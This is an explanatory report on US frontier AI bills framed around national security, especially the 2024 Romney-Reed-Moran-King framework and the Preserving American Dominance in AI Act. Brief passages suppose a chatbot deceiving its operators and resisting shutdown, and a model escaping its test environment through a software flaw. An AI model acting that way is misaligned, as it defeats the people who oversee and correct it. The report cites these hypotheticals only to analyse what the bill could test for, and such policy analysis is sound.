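# Frontier AI Bills in the US Congress Framed Around National Security, and What Became of Them

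## How AI bills move through Congress and how their progress can be measured

Frontier AI bills are proposals in Congress to oversee the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the largest ones built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Members of both parties have written such bills since 2024. Many sponsors justify oversight on grounds of national security: someone might use a model to make a weapon or break into a computer network, or a foreign government might steal or sabotage the model. Other bills address many of the same issues, but their sponsors argue that AI should be reliable, accountable and under human control. The legislative record can show whether the security argument helps a bill advance, but progress has to be defined carefully because most bills on any subject fail.

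### The path of a bill

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The Speaker of the House sends a House bill to every committee with authority over some part of its text, while the Senate nearly always sends a bill only to the committee whose subject predominates. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and each committee's chair decides which ones get attention, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

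That attention may start with a hearing, where agencies, companies and outside experts testify, but a bill can advance without one. The important step is normally the markup, where committee members amend the bill and vote on whether to "report" it, meaning to send it to the full chamber with a recommendation. Committees rarely mark up a bill that they expect to vote down. So when a bill dies in committee, it is usually because the chair never put it on the agenda, and there is no vote to show who opposed it.

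A reported bill goes on a calendar, a list of bills the chamber may take up. In the House, majority leaders choose which of these bills reach the floor. They bring up most bills under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. For a more contested bill, they can write special terms of debate and pass it by simple majority.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a simple majority cannot end debate on it. Opponents can hold up a bill until three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, vote to end debate, and that procedure takes days of floor time. The faster alternative is unanimous consent, under which the Senate agrees to take up or pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Leaders seldom spend days of floor time on a narrow technical bill, so a single senator can usually block one by objecting.

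Both chambers must then approve identical text. Often the second chamber accepts the first chamber's text. Otherwise the two trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise that neither chamber can amend. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the result, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Few bills become law. In 2024, members introduced 5,744 bills and 237 became public law, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The two figures do not match exactly because some of those laws began as bills in 2023. Another 785 measures were on the two chambers' calendars when the year's count closed, eligible for a floor vote but never given one.

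### The two-year clock

Each numbered Congress lasts two years, starting on January 3 of an odd-numbered year. The 118th ran from January 3, 2023 to January 3, 2025, and the 119th runs from then until January 3, 2027.

A bill remains pending through recesses and the break between a Congress's first and second years. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016), all pending legislation dies at a Congress's final adjournment because the next Congress is a newly elected body with no unfinished business. A sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce the bill under a new number and start over in committee, even if the old version nearly passed.

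The 118th Congress ended with a Senate sitting that lasted eight seconds, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025). Nextgov's *Here are the tech bills the 118th Congress passed* (2025) reported that many technology proposals expired with that Congress, including a bill on how federal agencies manage their software.

Congress tends to finish large bills shortly before the deadline, in the lame duck session that it has held after every election since 2000. *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists these bills, which often include the annual defense bill. As of early December 2026, the 119th Congress's unfinished AI bills have only the current lame duck session left in which to pass.

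### Must-pass bills and the committees that control them

A must-pass bill is one that Congress is expected to enact every year. The main one for AI policy is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row with an enacted defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and that year's act ran to 794 pages. A member whose small bill has no hope of getting floor time can try to add its text to the NDAA. The Intelligence Authorization Act, the annual law on the intelligence agencies, is also often enacted as part of the NDAA, as it was in 2024.

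Bills now commonly become law as part of other bills. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, give the example of Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican who introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress. One passed the House and none became law under its own number, but 11 had most of their language included in other bills that became law, several through the NDAA. The same happened to ten of the 30 bills introduced by Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat in the minority party. The political scientists Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, in *More Effective Than We Thought*, call such bills "hitchhikers" and found that counting them makes Congress look more productive and less partisan than the usual tallies do.

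A bill's chance of being added to an annual defense or intelligence act depends heavily on which committee has jurisdiction over it. The House and Senate Armed Services committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and the two Intelligence committees write the intelligence act. A bill that gives a task to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency therefore goes first to a committee that produces a law nearly every year. A bill that requires AI companies to test their products and has a Commerce Department office check the results goes to other committees. In the Senate, it goes to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In the House, it goes to the Energy and Commerce Committee or the Science Committee, which oversees federal work on technical standards. None of these committees has an annual bill that becomes law as reliably as the NDAA.

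A provision that would normally go to a Commerce committee can still be added to the NDAA. If a member's amendment falls under another committee's jurisdiction, the House Armed Services Committee typically requires a letter from that committee's chair waiving the right to review it. A chair who dislikes the provision can refuse to write the letter. In the Senate, floor amendments to the NDAA usually come up under unanimous consent agreements, so a single senator who objects also has leverage. Even if a provision passes one chamber, negotiators can still drop it when they settle the final text.

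Committee referral depends on what a bill's provisions would do, so a security argument alone does not send a bill to a more sympathetic committee. A bill that opens with ten pages on bioweapons will probably still go to Commerce if its provisions regulate commercial software.

### Frontier models, compute thresholds and CAISI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models that meet this definition change every few months, but a law needs a fixed criterion, so bills often use a training-compute threshold, which covers any model whose training took more than a stated number of arithmetic operations. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations, which President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used to decide which developers had to report to the government. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over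 three years to do that many.

Counting operations is useful because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, while nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do until it exists. But training methods improve, so a model trained next year with less computation may match one that exceeds the threshold today, and a fixed threshold would not cover it. Some bills therefore let an agency revise the number.

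The dangers these bills name most often are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The bills usually also list cyberattacks, as a separate item.

Many of the bills also involve the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The office began as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). By late 2026 it had a third name, which is the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. The page describes the center's main job in the same words as NIST's 2025 slides, except that "SI"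 replaces "AI". To limit confusion, this report uses CAISI, the office's name for most of the 119th Congress.

CAISI tests models for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, using unclassified information. It also examines foreign systems; NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI works with American developers through voluntary agreements, and the standards it helps industry write are also voluntary. A bill that gives CAISI more staff or a firmer legal basis may therefore leave companies as free as before to refuse to work with it.

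### Telling a security bill from a safety bill

A security-framed bill is one whose title, findings or sponsors justify it mainly by concerns about weapons, cyberattacks or foreign adversaries. Findings are the statements of fact that many bills give near the beginning as reasons for acting. A safety-framed bill is one justified mainly by concerns about the reliability, accountability or controllability of AI itself. The classification depends on the title and findings or, if those don't settle it, on what the sponsors said when they introduced the bill.

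The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024 is clearly framed around security, since its sponsors presented it as protection against cyber threats and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023 is clearly framed around safety, since it dealt with transparency and accountability in how organizations use AI. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is mixed, because it covered both weaponization by adversaries and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Counting a mixed bill in either group would bias any comparison between them, so it needs a separate category.

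The rule deliberately sorts bills by the reasons given for them, so two bills with opposite framings could require the same test of the same model. If it sorted them by their contents, there would be no way to examine whether the argument made a difference.

### A ladder of progress

The Center for Effective Lawmaking's *Methodology*, which the political scientists Volden and Wiseman use to score members of Congress, tracks each bill through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by its own chamber, and enactment. Since the 2021–2023 Congress, it has also given sponsors credit for "hitchhikers", bills whose text is enacted as part of another law. To find them, a computer counts the five-word sequences that a bill and an enacted law share, then divides by the number that appear in either. A four-page bill inside a 794-page law would score close to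 zero on this ratio, and the Center also applies other criteria, including bill length.

A scale slightly different from the Center's works better for a few AI bills. It should include a lowest stage for proposals that senators announced but never filed, and it should separate hearings from committee votes, which the Center's scale combines.

| Rung | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Never introduced | Members have published a framework or draft, but nobody has filed it as a bill |
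| Introduced only | The bill has a number and a committee, and nothing more |
| Hearing held | A committee has taken testimony on the bill itself |
| Reported by committee | A committee has voted to send the bill to its chamber |
| Passed by one chamber | The House or Senate has approved the text, alone or inside a larger bill |
| Enacted | The text has become law, alone or inside another law |

A bill can skip stages, moving from "introduced only" to "enacted" without a hearing if its text goes into the NDAA. If the Senate adds a bill to its version of the NDAA but negotiators remove it, the bill stops at "passed by one chamber". A bill stays at its current stage when a senator blocks a request for unanimous consent. A general hearing on AI risk does not count as progress for any particular bill, even if witnesses mention that bill often.

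The ladder measures only how far a bill advances, so it can overstate what the bill achieved. Suppose a sponsor proposes that companies pass a government test before releasing a model, but the version that becomes law only tells an agency to study such tests. The sponsor has a law, but no company has to do anything. Each bill's record should therefore show, separately from its rung and framing, whether the bill would place a binding duty on developers, meaning a requirement backed by penalties, or only give work to a government agency. Duties on companies attract organized opposition, which agency reports seldom do.

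Each bill's legislative vehicle should also be recorded separately. If security-framed bills advanced further, the argument may have persuaded people. It might equally be that those bills required less of companies, or that Armed Services and Intelligence members had an annual law to put them in. Sponsors know all this when they draft, and some may choose the security argument because they already have the NDAA in mind. The most informative comparisons are between bills that had similar requirements and took similar legislative routes but were justified by different arguments, and there are few of those.

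## From warnings about weapons to the first Senate framework, 2023 to spring 2024

Senators heard about many AI risks in 2023, including fraud, biased decisions, election interference and lost jobs. The argument about weapons came largely from national security specialists. In April 2023 Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a nonprofit research organization with long ties to the US military, testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee. Matheny warned that someone could use large models to develop "very capable cyber weapons, very capable biological weapons", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023). Matheny (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND summary of the testimony, that the most likely danger came from models that an adversary had stolen from the United States or built with American technology. Weapons and theft became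 the two main themes of the bills framed around national security.

### The September 2023 hearing

On September 19, 2023, the Senate Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on emerging threats held a hearing on advanced technology and national security. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Mitt Romney of Utah was its senior Republican. Romney and four colleagues later cited the hearing in the findings of their December 2024 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

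All three witnesses had held national security jobs in government. They disagreed about how much AI had changed the danger (transcript, U.S. Senate, *Advanced Technology*, 2023).

Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that dangerous technologies were getting cheaper. The American bioweapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the same steps with a handful of trained staff, although its biological attacks failed. Gene editing has become much easier since then. Allen added that American biosecurity rules mostly restrict access to listed pathogens, but an AI system might help someone design one that isn't listed.

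Jeff Alstott of RAND went further, telling the senators that existing AI could help non-state groups plan an attack that would cause a pandemic. Alstott said better systems would eventually let one person kill millions. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain fissile material, but Alstott argued that knowledge has been the last barrier to causing a pandemic, because living cells do the manufacturing.

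Alstott also pointed out that most uses of AI already have a regulator, such as the Department of Transportation for self-driving cars, but no agency had clear authority to stop a company from releasing a model that would predictably get millions of people killed. Alstott suggested giving that authority to a new independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy.

The written version, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), was more specific. Under its proposals, owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips would report the clusters to the government and check who was using them for very large computations. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to protect them from theft. Independent assessors would examine such models before, during and after training, much as the Federal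 Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and the government could hold back unsafe models. Two further proposals concerned companies that make DNA to order. Most of the AI proposals reappeared in some form in the senators' framework seven months later.

At the end of the hearing, Alstott argued that a new regulator could start with national security and public safety because Americans largely agree on them despite their diverse values. The areas of widest agreement may not be the areas of greatest danger. Hassan was also worried about AI systems that behave in unexpected ways, and wanted hardware that would eventually run only "fundamentally safe" systems. Dewey Murdick, the third witness, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied that nobody yet had a clear idea of how to build such controls into hardware.

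### The evidence on biological weapons at the time

Murdick doubted that chatbots had changed much for would-be bioterrorists. Murdick said the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that measures such as screening DNA orders probably deserved higher priority.

Researchers had little evidence to settle the disagreement. Hassan mentioned a researcher who had told senators the week before that a team had gotten Meta's model to give instructions for a biological weapon, using $800 and a few hours' work. That was a serious warning about the model's safeguards, but it did not show whether the instructions would work or were any better than what a determined person could find elsewhere.

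In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) reported that the chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens, explained how to produce them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. This exercise also lacked a comparison group using only a search engine.

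RAND was running an experiment in which small teams played attackers and planned a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored the plans. Alstott told Hassan in September that the experiment was unfinished. RAND published the results in January 2024 and reported no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. With so few teams, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and the models it tested are now about three years old.

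The U.S. Senate letter (2024) that introduced the April framework cites RAND's 2023 interim report but not these results. In the letter, the senators acknowledged that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, but they worried that a single tool would gather it for people with no expertise.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal licensing framework

Eleven days before the hearing, two other senators, Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), had proposed much broader AI regulation. They led the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on technology. Their plan was a short outline with five parts, reproduced in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

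The first part called for an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the example. Companies whose models were used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would need licenses too. To get one, a company would have to test its models before release, manage risks and data, and report harmful incidents. The licensing body could audit applicants, and the senators suggested also letting state attorneys general enforce the rules.

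The other parts covered lawsuits by people whom AI had harmed, disclosure of training data, protections for children, and export controls. Only the export controls, which were meant to keep American models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries, concerned national security. The outline is framed around safety and does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

Hawley and Blumenthal scheduled a hearing for September 12 with the president of Microsoft, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia and a law professor, according to the U.S. Senate announcement (2023) of their framework. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. But the licensing plan was never introduced, and the bill on testing advanced models that the two senators filed in September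 2025 was a different proposal.

### The executive order's reporting rule

President Biden acted before Congress did, signing Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 had the most direct consequences for frontier developers because it directed the Commerce Department to make them report to the government (Federal Register, 2023).

A company training a covered model, or intending to, had to describe its training plans and how it was protecting them from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it secured them. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to behave dangerously. Until the government issued testing guidance, these had to include the results of any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier to acquire, found software vulnerabilities,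 or could copy itself, which is closer to loss of control than to weapons.

The order set temporary thresholds, which Commerce could later change:

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 training operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 training operations |
| Computing clusters | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, in one data center with fast internal connections |

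A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would need about 12 days to train a model at the general threshold. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because a specialized model far smaller than a chatbot can still be useful to someone making a weapon. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks.

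Biden had no new law to rely on, so the order based the developers' reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University described as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense. Using that act legally required the order to present information about commercial software as something the government needed for national defense. Section 4.2 required developers to report, but it did not let the government stop them from training or releasing a model.

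The rule also depended on who was president. Donald Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A 2026 order provides for voluntary national security oversight of advanced models, without licensing.

### The April 2024 framework

On April 16, 2024, nine months before the repeal, four senators asked Congress to consider a "permanent framework". Romney wrote it with Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat; Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican; and Angus King, a Maine independent. They presented it in a letter to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three other senators who were leading the Senate's work on AI. It was a proposal for discussion and had no bill number.

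The framework would have covered only models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and were either broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took the 10^26 figure from the executive order and wanted it reviewed regularly. They expected the framework to cover only future models. But they left out the order's lower threshold for biological models, so a specialized system for designing proteins or viruses would probably not have been covered, even though biological weapons were central to their case.

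Under the framework, companies selling or renting large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases or heavy use and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Developers would notify the government before starting to train a frontier model. They would also have to build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks or theft of the model.

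The framework went well beyond the executive order by requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model. The evaluation for a license could consider only whether the model's safeguards against the four threats were good enough. Licenses would come in tiers. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, which lets anyone download and modify it, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or to restricted public use. The framework named no penalties, but companies could hardly treat the license requirement as optional.

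The senators did not settle who would issue the licenses. They listed four possibilities:

- A new interagency body, modeled on the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks.
- The Commerce Department, using NIST and the department's export control bureau.
- The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with nuclear secrets.
- A new agency.

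Alstott had named the last three at the hearing. His fourth was Homeland Security, which Romney had said already had "so much on their plate". None of the options put the Pentagon in charge, so there was no obvious reason for a bill based on the framework to start in the Armed Services Committee, even though Reed chaired it.

### Why the senators kept to four threats

The letter opens with risks the framework leaves out, including disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy and the future of work. The senators wrote that Congress should consider those too, and that their proposal would supplement other measures. They focused on weapons because the damage could be catastrophic and many official bodies had already warned about it, including the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

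The senators also wanted to limit the burden on industry, so that American companies would keep their lead over foreign adversaries and new rules would not keep small companies out of the market. A high compute threshold and a short list of threats served both aims. In the U.S. Senate press release *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Moran spoke of reducing security risks while letting innovators "secure a competitive edge over our adversaries". Romney described risks to "our humanity at large" as well as to national security, a somewhat wider concern than the framework's text reflected.

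The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, objected to the framework's narrow scope. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI welcomed the framework as one of the first in Congress to directly address extreme risks, and praised the senators' interest in international coordination. But it asked them to cover loss of control as well as misuse, since a system that its developers cannot control could cause a catastrophe even when everyone using it means well. Under the April text, an evaluator who found that a model resisted its operators' instructions would have had no clear ground for refusing a license, unless the problem also weakened the safeguards against weapons.

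### What the May 2024 roadmap took up

MIRI sent its response on May 17, the last day for comments. Two days earlier, the senators who had received the letter had released their own roadmap for the Senate's committees, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Schumer, Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and Democrat Martin Heinrich had first held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts.

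The roadmap does not mention the April framework, though it endorses several pending AI bills by name. Its most concrete request is at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. The Hill described the roadmap as light on calls for specific regulation.

The working group did share some of the April framework's concerns. It wrote that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons, and supported funding for federal agencies to assess and reduce AI-enhanced CBRN threats. It asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant" a requirement to test models before release. The April framework had already specified models above 10^26 operations. The working group preferred rules based on what a model can do, with substitute measures where tests were not yet good enough.

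Both groups had drawn on the same forums and expert warnings, so the overlap does not show that the April framework influenced the roadmap. The working group did not recommend a license or a new regulator, and it left the design of any binding rules to the regular committees. The framework's four sponsors still had to turn it into a bill.

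## The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of December 2024

Eight months after publishing their framework, Romney, Reed, Moran and King developed it into the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, S. 5616, which they introduced on December 19, 2024, with Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor. The bill would have created an office in the Commerce Department with the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Anyone who knowingly released a model despite such a ban could have faced up to ten years in prison.

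The bill was softer than the senators' April framework, which would have required every developer of a frontier model to get a license before release. Under the bill, a developer would test its own model and notify the government, which would then have to decide whether to object. The senators also dropped the tiered licenses and the requirement to notify the government before training.

The sponsors compared the new procedure to reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. CFIUS examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks and often approves them with conditions. Under the bill, the new office could not approve a release with conditions and could only prohibit it or let it proceed.

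### Which models the bill covered

The Senate text sets three conditions for a "covered" model. Its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations. It must be general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. People in the United States must also be able to use it, so a Chinese model available to Americans through an app would meet this condition.

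As in the April framework, the 10^26 threshold also applied to specialized biological models. A company that trained a model on viral genomes with 10^24 operations would not have had to report it under the bill. Biden's executive order, still in force that December, set the reporting threshold for such models at 10^23 operations.

The condition about American users fits badly with the rest of the bill. Most of the duties begin before release, when nobody outside the company can use the model, so a lawyer could argue that an unreleased model isn't yet covered. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make pre-release review pointless, but clearer drafting would have ruled it out.

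The bill defined "deploy" as giving someone outside the developer's custody access to a model. A company could therefore have used a new model for its own research for months without any review. This gap was fairly minor in 2024, but it matters more now that AI does a growing share of the work inside the leading labs.

The Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, but only Congress could have adopted them. If someone had built an equally dangerous model with half the computation, the office would have had no authority over it until Congress amended the law.

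When the senators introduced the bill, they expected it to apply only to future models, which the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan "Preserving American Dominance in AI Act"* (2024) described as "still yet to be developed". Such a model soon appeared. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and outside estimates put its training well above 10^26 operations. The leading models of late 2026 have very probably passed that level too, but companies seldom publish their training totals, so any count of the models above it relies on outside estimates. The bill had no exemption for models already on the market.

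### A new office and its rules

A Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety would run the new AI Safety Review Office. The bill required the Under Secretary to have experience in national security but did not require experience in AI. The staff had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and the Under Secretary could hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill authorized $50 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending law.

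The bill would have given the binding powers to the new office. The AI Safety Institute, the subject of separate bills that other senators were trying to pass, would have stayed outside this chain of command. It could have offered developers advice and technical help, which they would have been free to ignore.

The office would have had to issue red-teaming standards within a year of enactment, covering training and the selection and processing of training data. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have written or chosen standards to protect model weights from theft. Developers would have had to follow both sets of standards and report how they complied. The bill set no deadline for the cybersecurity standards, which is odd given the sponsors' strong concern about foreign adversaries stealing American models.

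The bill would also have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to record a foreign customer's name, internet address and real owners, and to find out where the customer would use the product. Sellers would have had to report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. Banks have followed similar "know-your-customer" rules for decades.

The bill treated any company organized under American law as an American person, whoever owned it. A foreign buyer could therefore have avoided the standards for foreign customers by setting up a company in Delaware and renting computing power through it.

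The bill would have required owners of very large data centers, those with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, to report each facility's location and owner. Biden's order used the same threshold. Running at that maximum, a facility would take about 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of the maximum, and at 40 percent it would take 29 days.

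Any facility at the threshold could train a covered model in about a month. A facility with a tenth of the capacity would need close to ten months, and its owner would not have had to report it. Owners also would not have had to say who was using their machines or for what. The government would have learned where the largest facilities were, which would help if it later wanted to inspect them, but it could not have learned from the reports alone that anyone was training a frontier model.

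### One model's path through the review

Suppose an American company trains a chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. Training takes about 58 days in a data center that just meets the reporting threshold and runs at 40 percent of its maximum capacity. The company has followed the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards throughout and now wants to sell access to the chatbot.

First, the company must take what the sponsors called a "take-home test". The office designs the test, but the company runs it and sends in the results. The test measures whether the model makes it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. To judge that, the office must already have set a "baseline risk", which is a person's ability to create such a threat without access to any covered model.

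The senators had chosen a sensible comparison, much like the one RAND made between teams with and without a chatbot. But the baseline would have been hard to set. The bill refers to "a person", so the Under Secretary would have had to choose whose abilities to measure, and a chatbot that greatly helps a beginner may be useless to a trained virologist. The baseline also allowed for help from models below the threshold, so it would have risen as those models improved, and a new covered model would have added less.

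Existing covered models did not count toward the baseline, so a company could not have defended its chatbot by pointing out that a competitor's frontier model already gave the same answers.

After the test, the company would notify the Under Secretary in writing and submit its findings. The office could then choose to review the model. Reviewers would score the company's results against a standard rubric, ask for any other materials they needed, and decide whether the company's safeguards were good enough. To prohibit the release, the Under Secretary would have to find that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of the five listed kinds. The company would get an explanation and could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

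The table shows the worst case for the company, assuming that every official takes the full time allowed and the company files each request on the day it gets bad news.

| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The Under Secretary accepts the company's notice | No limit | Day 0 |
| The office reviews the model | 90 days | Day 90 |
| The Under Secretary notifies the company of a ban | 5 days | Day 95 |
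| The office reviews the model again | 90 days | Day 185 |
| The Under Secretary notifies the company of a second ban | 5 days | Day 190 |
| The Secretary of Commerce decides the appeal | 90 days | Day 280 |

That is a little over nine months. A company that skipped the second review and appealed immediately would have an answer by day 185, and a company whose model raised no concerns would have one by day 95.

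Companies could have waited longer than 90 days, because the review period would have started only when the Under Secretary accepted the notice, and the bill set no deadline for accepting it. A short-staffed office could have taken weeks to accept a notice. The senators also didn't specify whether a company would need a new review each time it improved a model. Companies often release several versions of a model in a year, so a 90-day review for each version would have been a much heavier burden than one for each new generation.

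### Whether a company had to wait

The bill did not expressly require a company to delay a model's release during the 90 days, although the sponsors described them as a "window" to review the model, which suggests that the company would wait. Section 8 required developers to test a model and notify the government. Section 9 barred anyone from deploying a model that the Under Secretary had already prohibited. A company that released its model the day after its notice was accepted would not have broken either rule as written.

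The Secretary of Commerce could have issued a regulation to stop companies from releasing models while the office was still reviewing them. Section 8 would have allowed the Secretary to set timelines for the developers' duties, so a rule could have required notice at least 95 days before a release. But the text said "may", so a Secretary who disliked the law could have chosen not to issue such a rule.

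The gap might not have mattered much for a model that runs on the company's own servers. Providing access counts as deploying, so a ban would have required the company to switch the model off. But a ban in the middle of a review would have come too late for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. People would already have copies, and the company would have committed no crime by releasing the weights before the ban.

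The prison term applied only to people who knowingly deployed a prohibited model. For all other violations, the Under Secretary would have issued fines of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could have asked a federal court to enforce the law. The fines covered cloud companies, chip sellers and data center owners as well as AI developers. The maximum was the same for companies of any size, and the bill set no minimum.

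### What the office could not test for

The bill's national security framing narrowed its testing rules. The bill would have barred the Under Secretary from requiring companies to test for anything except chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and its red-teaming standards would have covered only the same risks.

If the company's own staff had noticed during tests that the chatbot deceived its operators and tried to prevent them from shutting it down, the office could not have required the company to investigate or banned the model for that reason. Biden's order had at least asked developers for any test results on whether a model could copy itself.

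The bill did not define "cyber", so an Under Secretary might have read the word broadly. A model that escapes from its test environment by exploiting a software flaw is carrying out a kind of cyberattack, whether or not a person told it to. The office could plausibly have tested for that ability, but it would have had a much weaker case for testing whether a model was honest or obeyed its operators.

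For everything else, the bill called for studies, with the Under Secretary reporting to Congress on "unforeseen challenges and new risks" from advanced AI within three years of enactment and every two years after that. The studies could have covered loss of control, though the bill did not mention it. Even if the bill had become law on the day the senators introduced it, the first study would not have been due until December 2027. MIRI had asked the senators in May to include loss of control in the evaluation, but they evidently decided not to.

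Some supporters described the bill as broader than it was. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed it as protection against both "misuse and misalignment" (MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*). A misaligned system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The bill's testing rules would have dealt with misalignment only where it increased one of the five listed risks. The group's president, Brad Carson, also called the bill the first comprehensive legislation on the existential risks of AI. That may have fairly described what supporters hoped the office would become.

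The security framing also affected how the sponsors described the duties on companies. In their release, they said they would help developers "identify red-teaming best practices" and protect industry from foreign adversaries. But the bill made the red-teaming standards compulsory, and violating them could cost $1 million a day. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* opened with a similarly favorable description, saying the bill was meant to assist frontier developers, but later listed the penalties.

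### Privacy, open models and the government's veto

The bill was pending for only two weeks, over the holidays, so the main objections to it have to be inferred from its text and from disputes over similar proposals.

The customer-identity rules raised a privacy concern because they had no minimum purchase. An American cloud company would have had to collect the same personal information from a student in Brazil renting a small server as from a foreign company renting thousands of chips. A cloud company can't know which customers are foreign until it has checked, so Americans would probably have had to show some proof of identity too.

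The senators had anticipated part of this objection. The Under Secretary's standards had to include privacy protections for customers' personal information, and the office needed procedures to protect companies' trade secrets. The standards also had to cover how companies would retain the information they collected, but the bill set no limit on how long they could keep it. A minimum purchase size would have answered most of the objection without weakening the bill much, since training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a small server provides.

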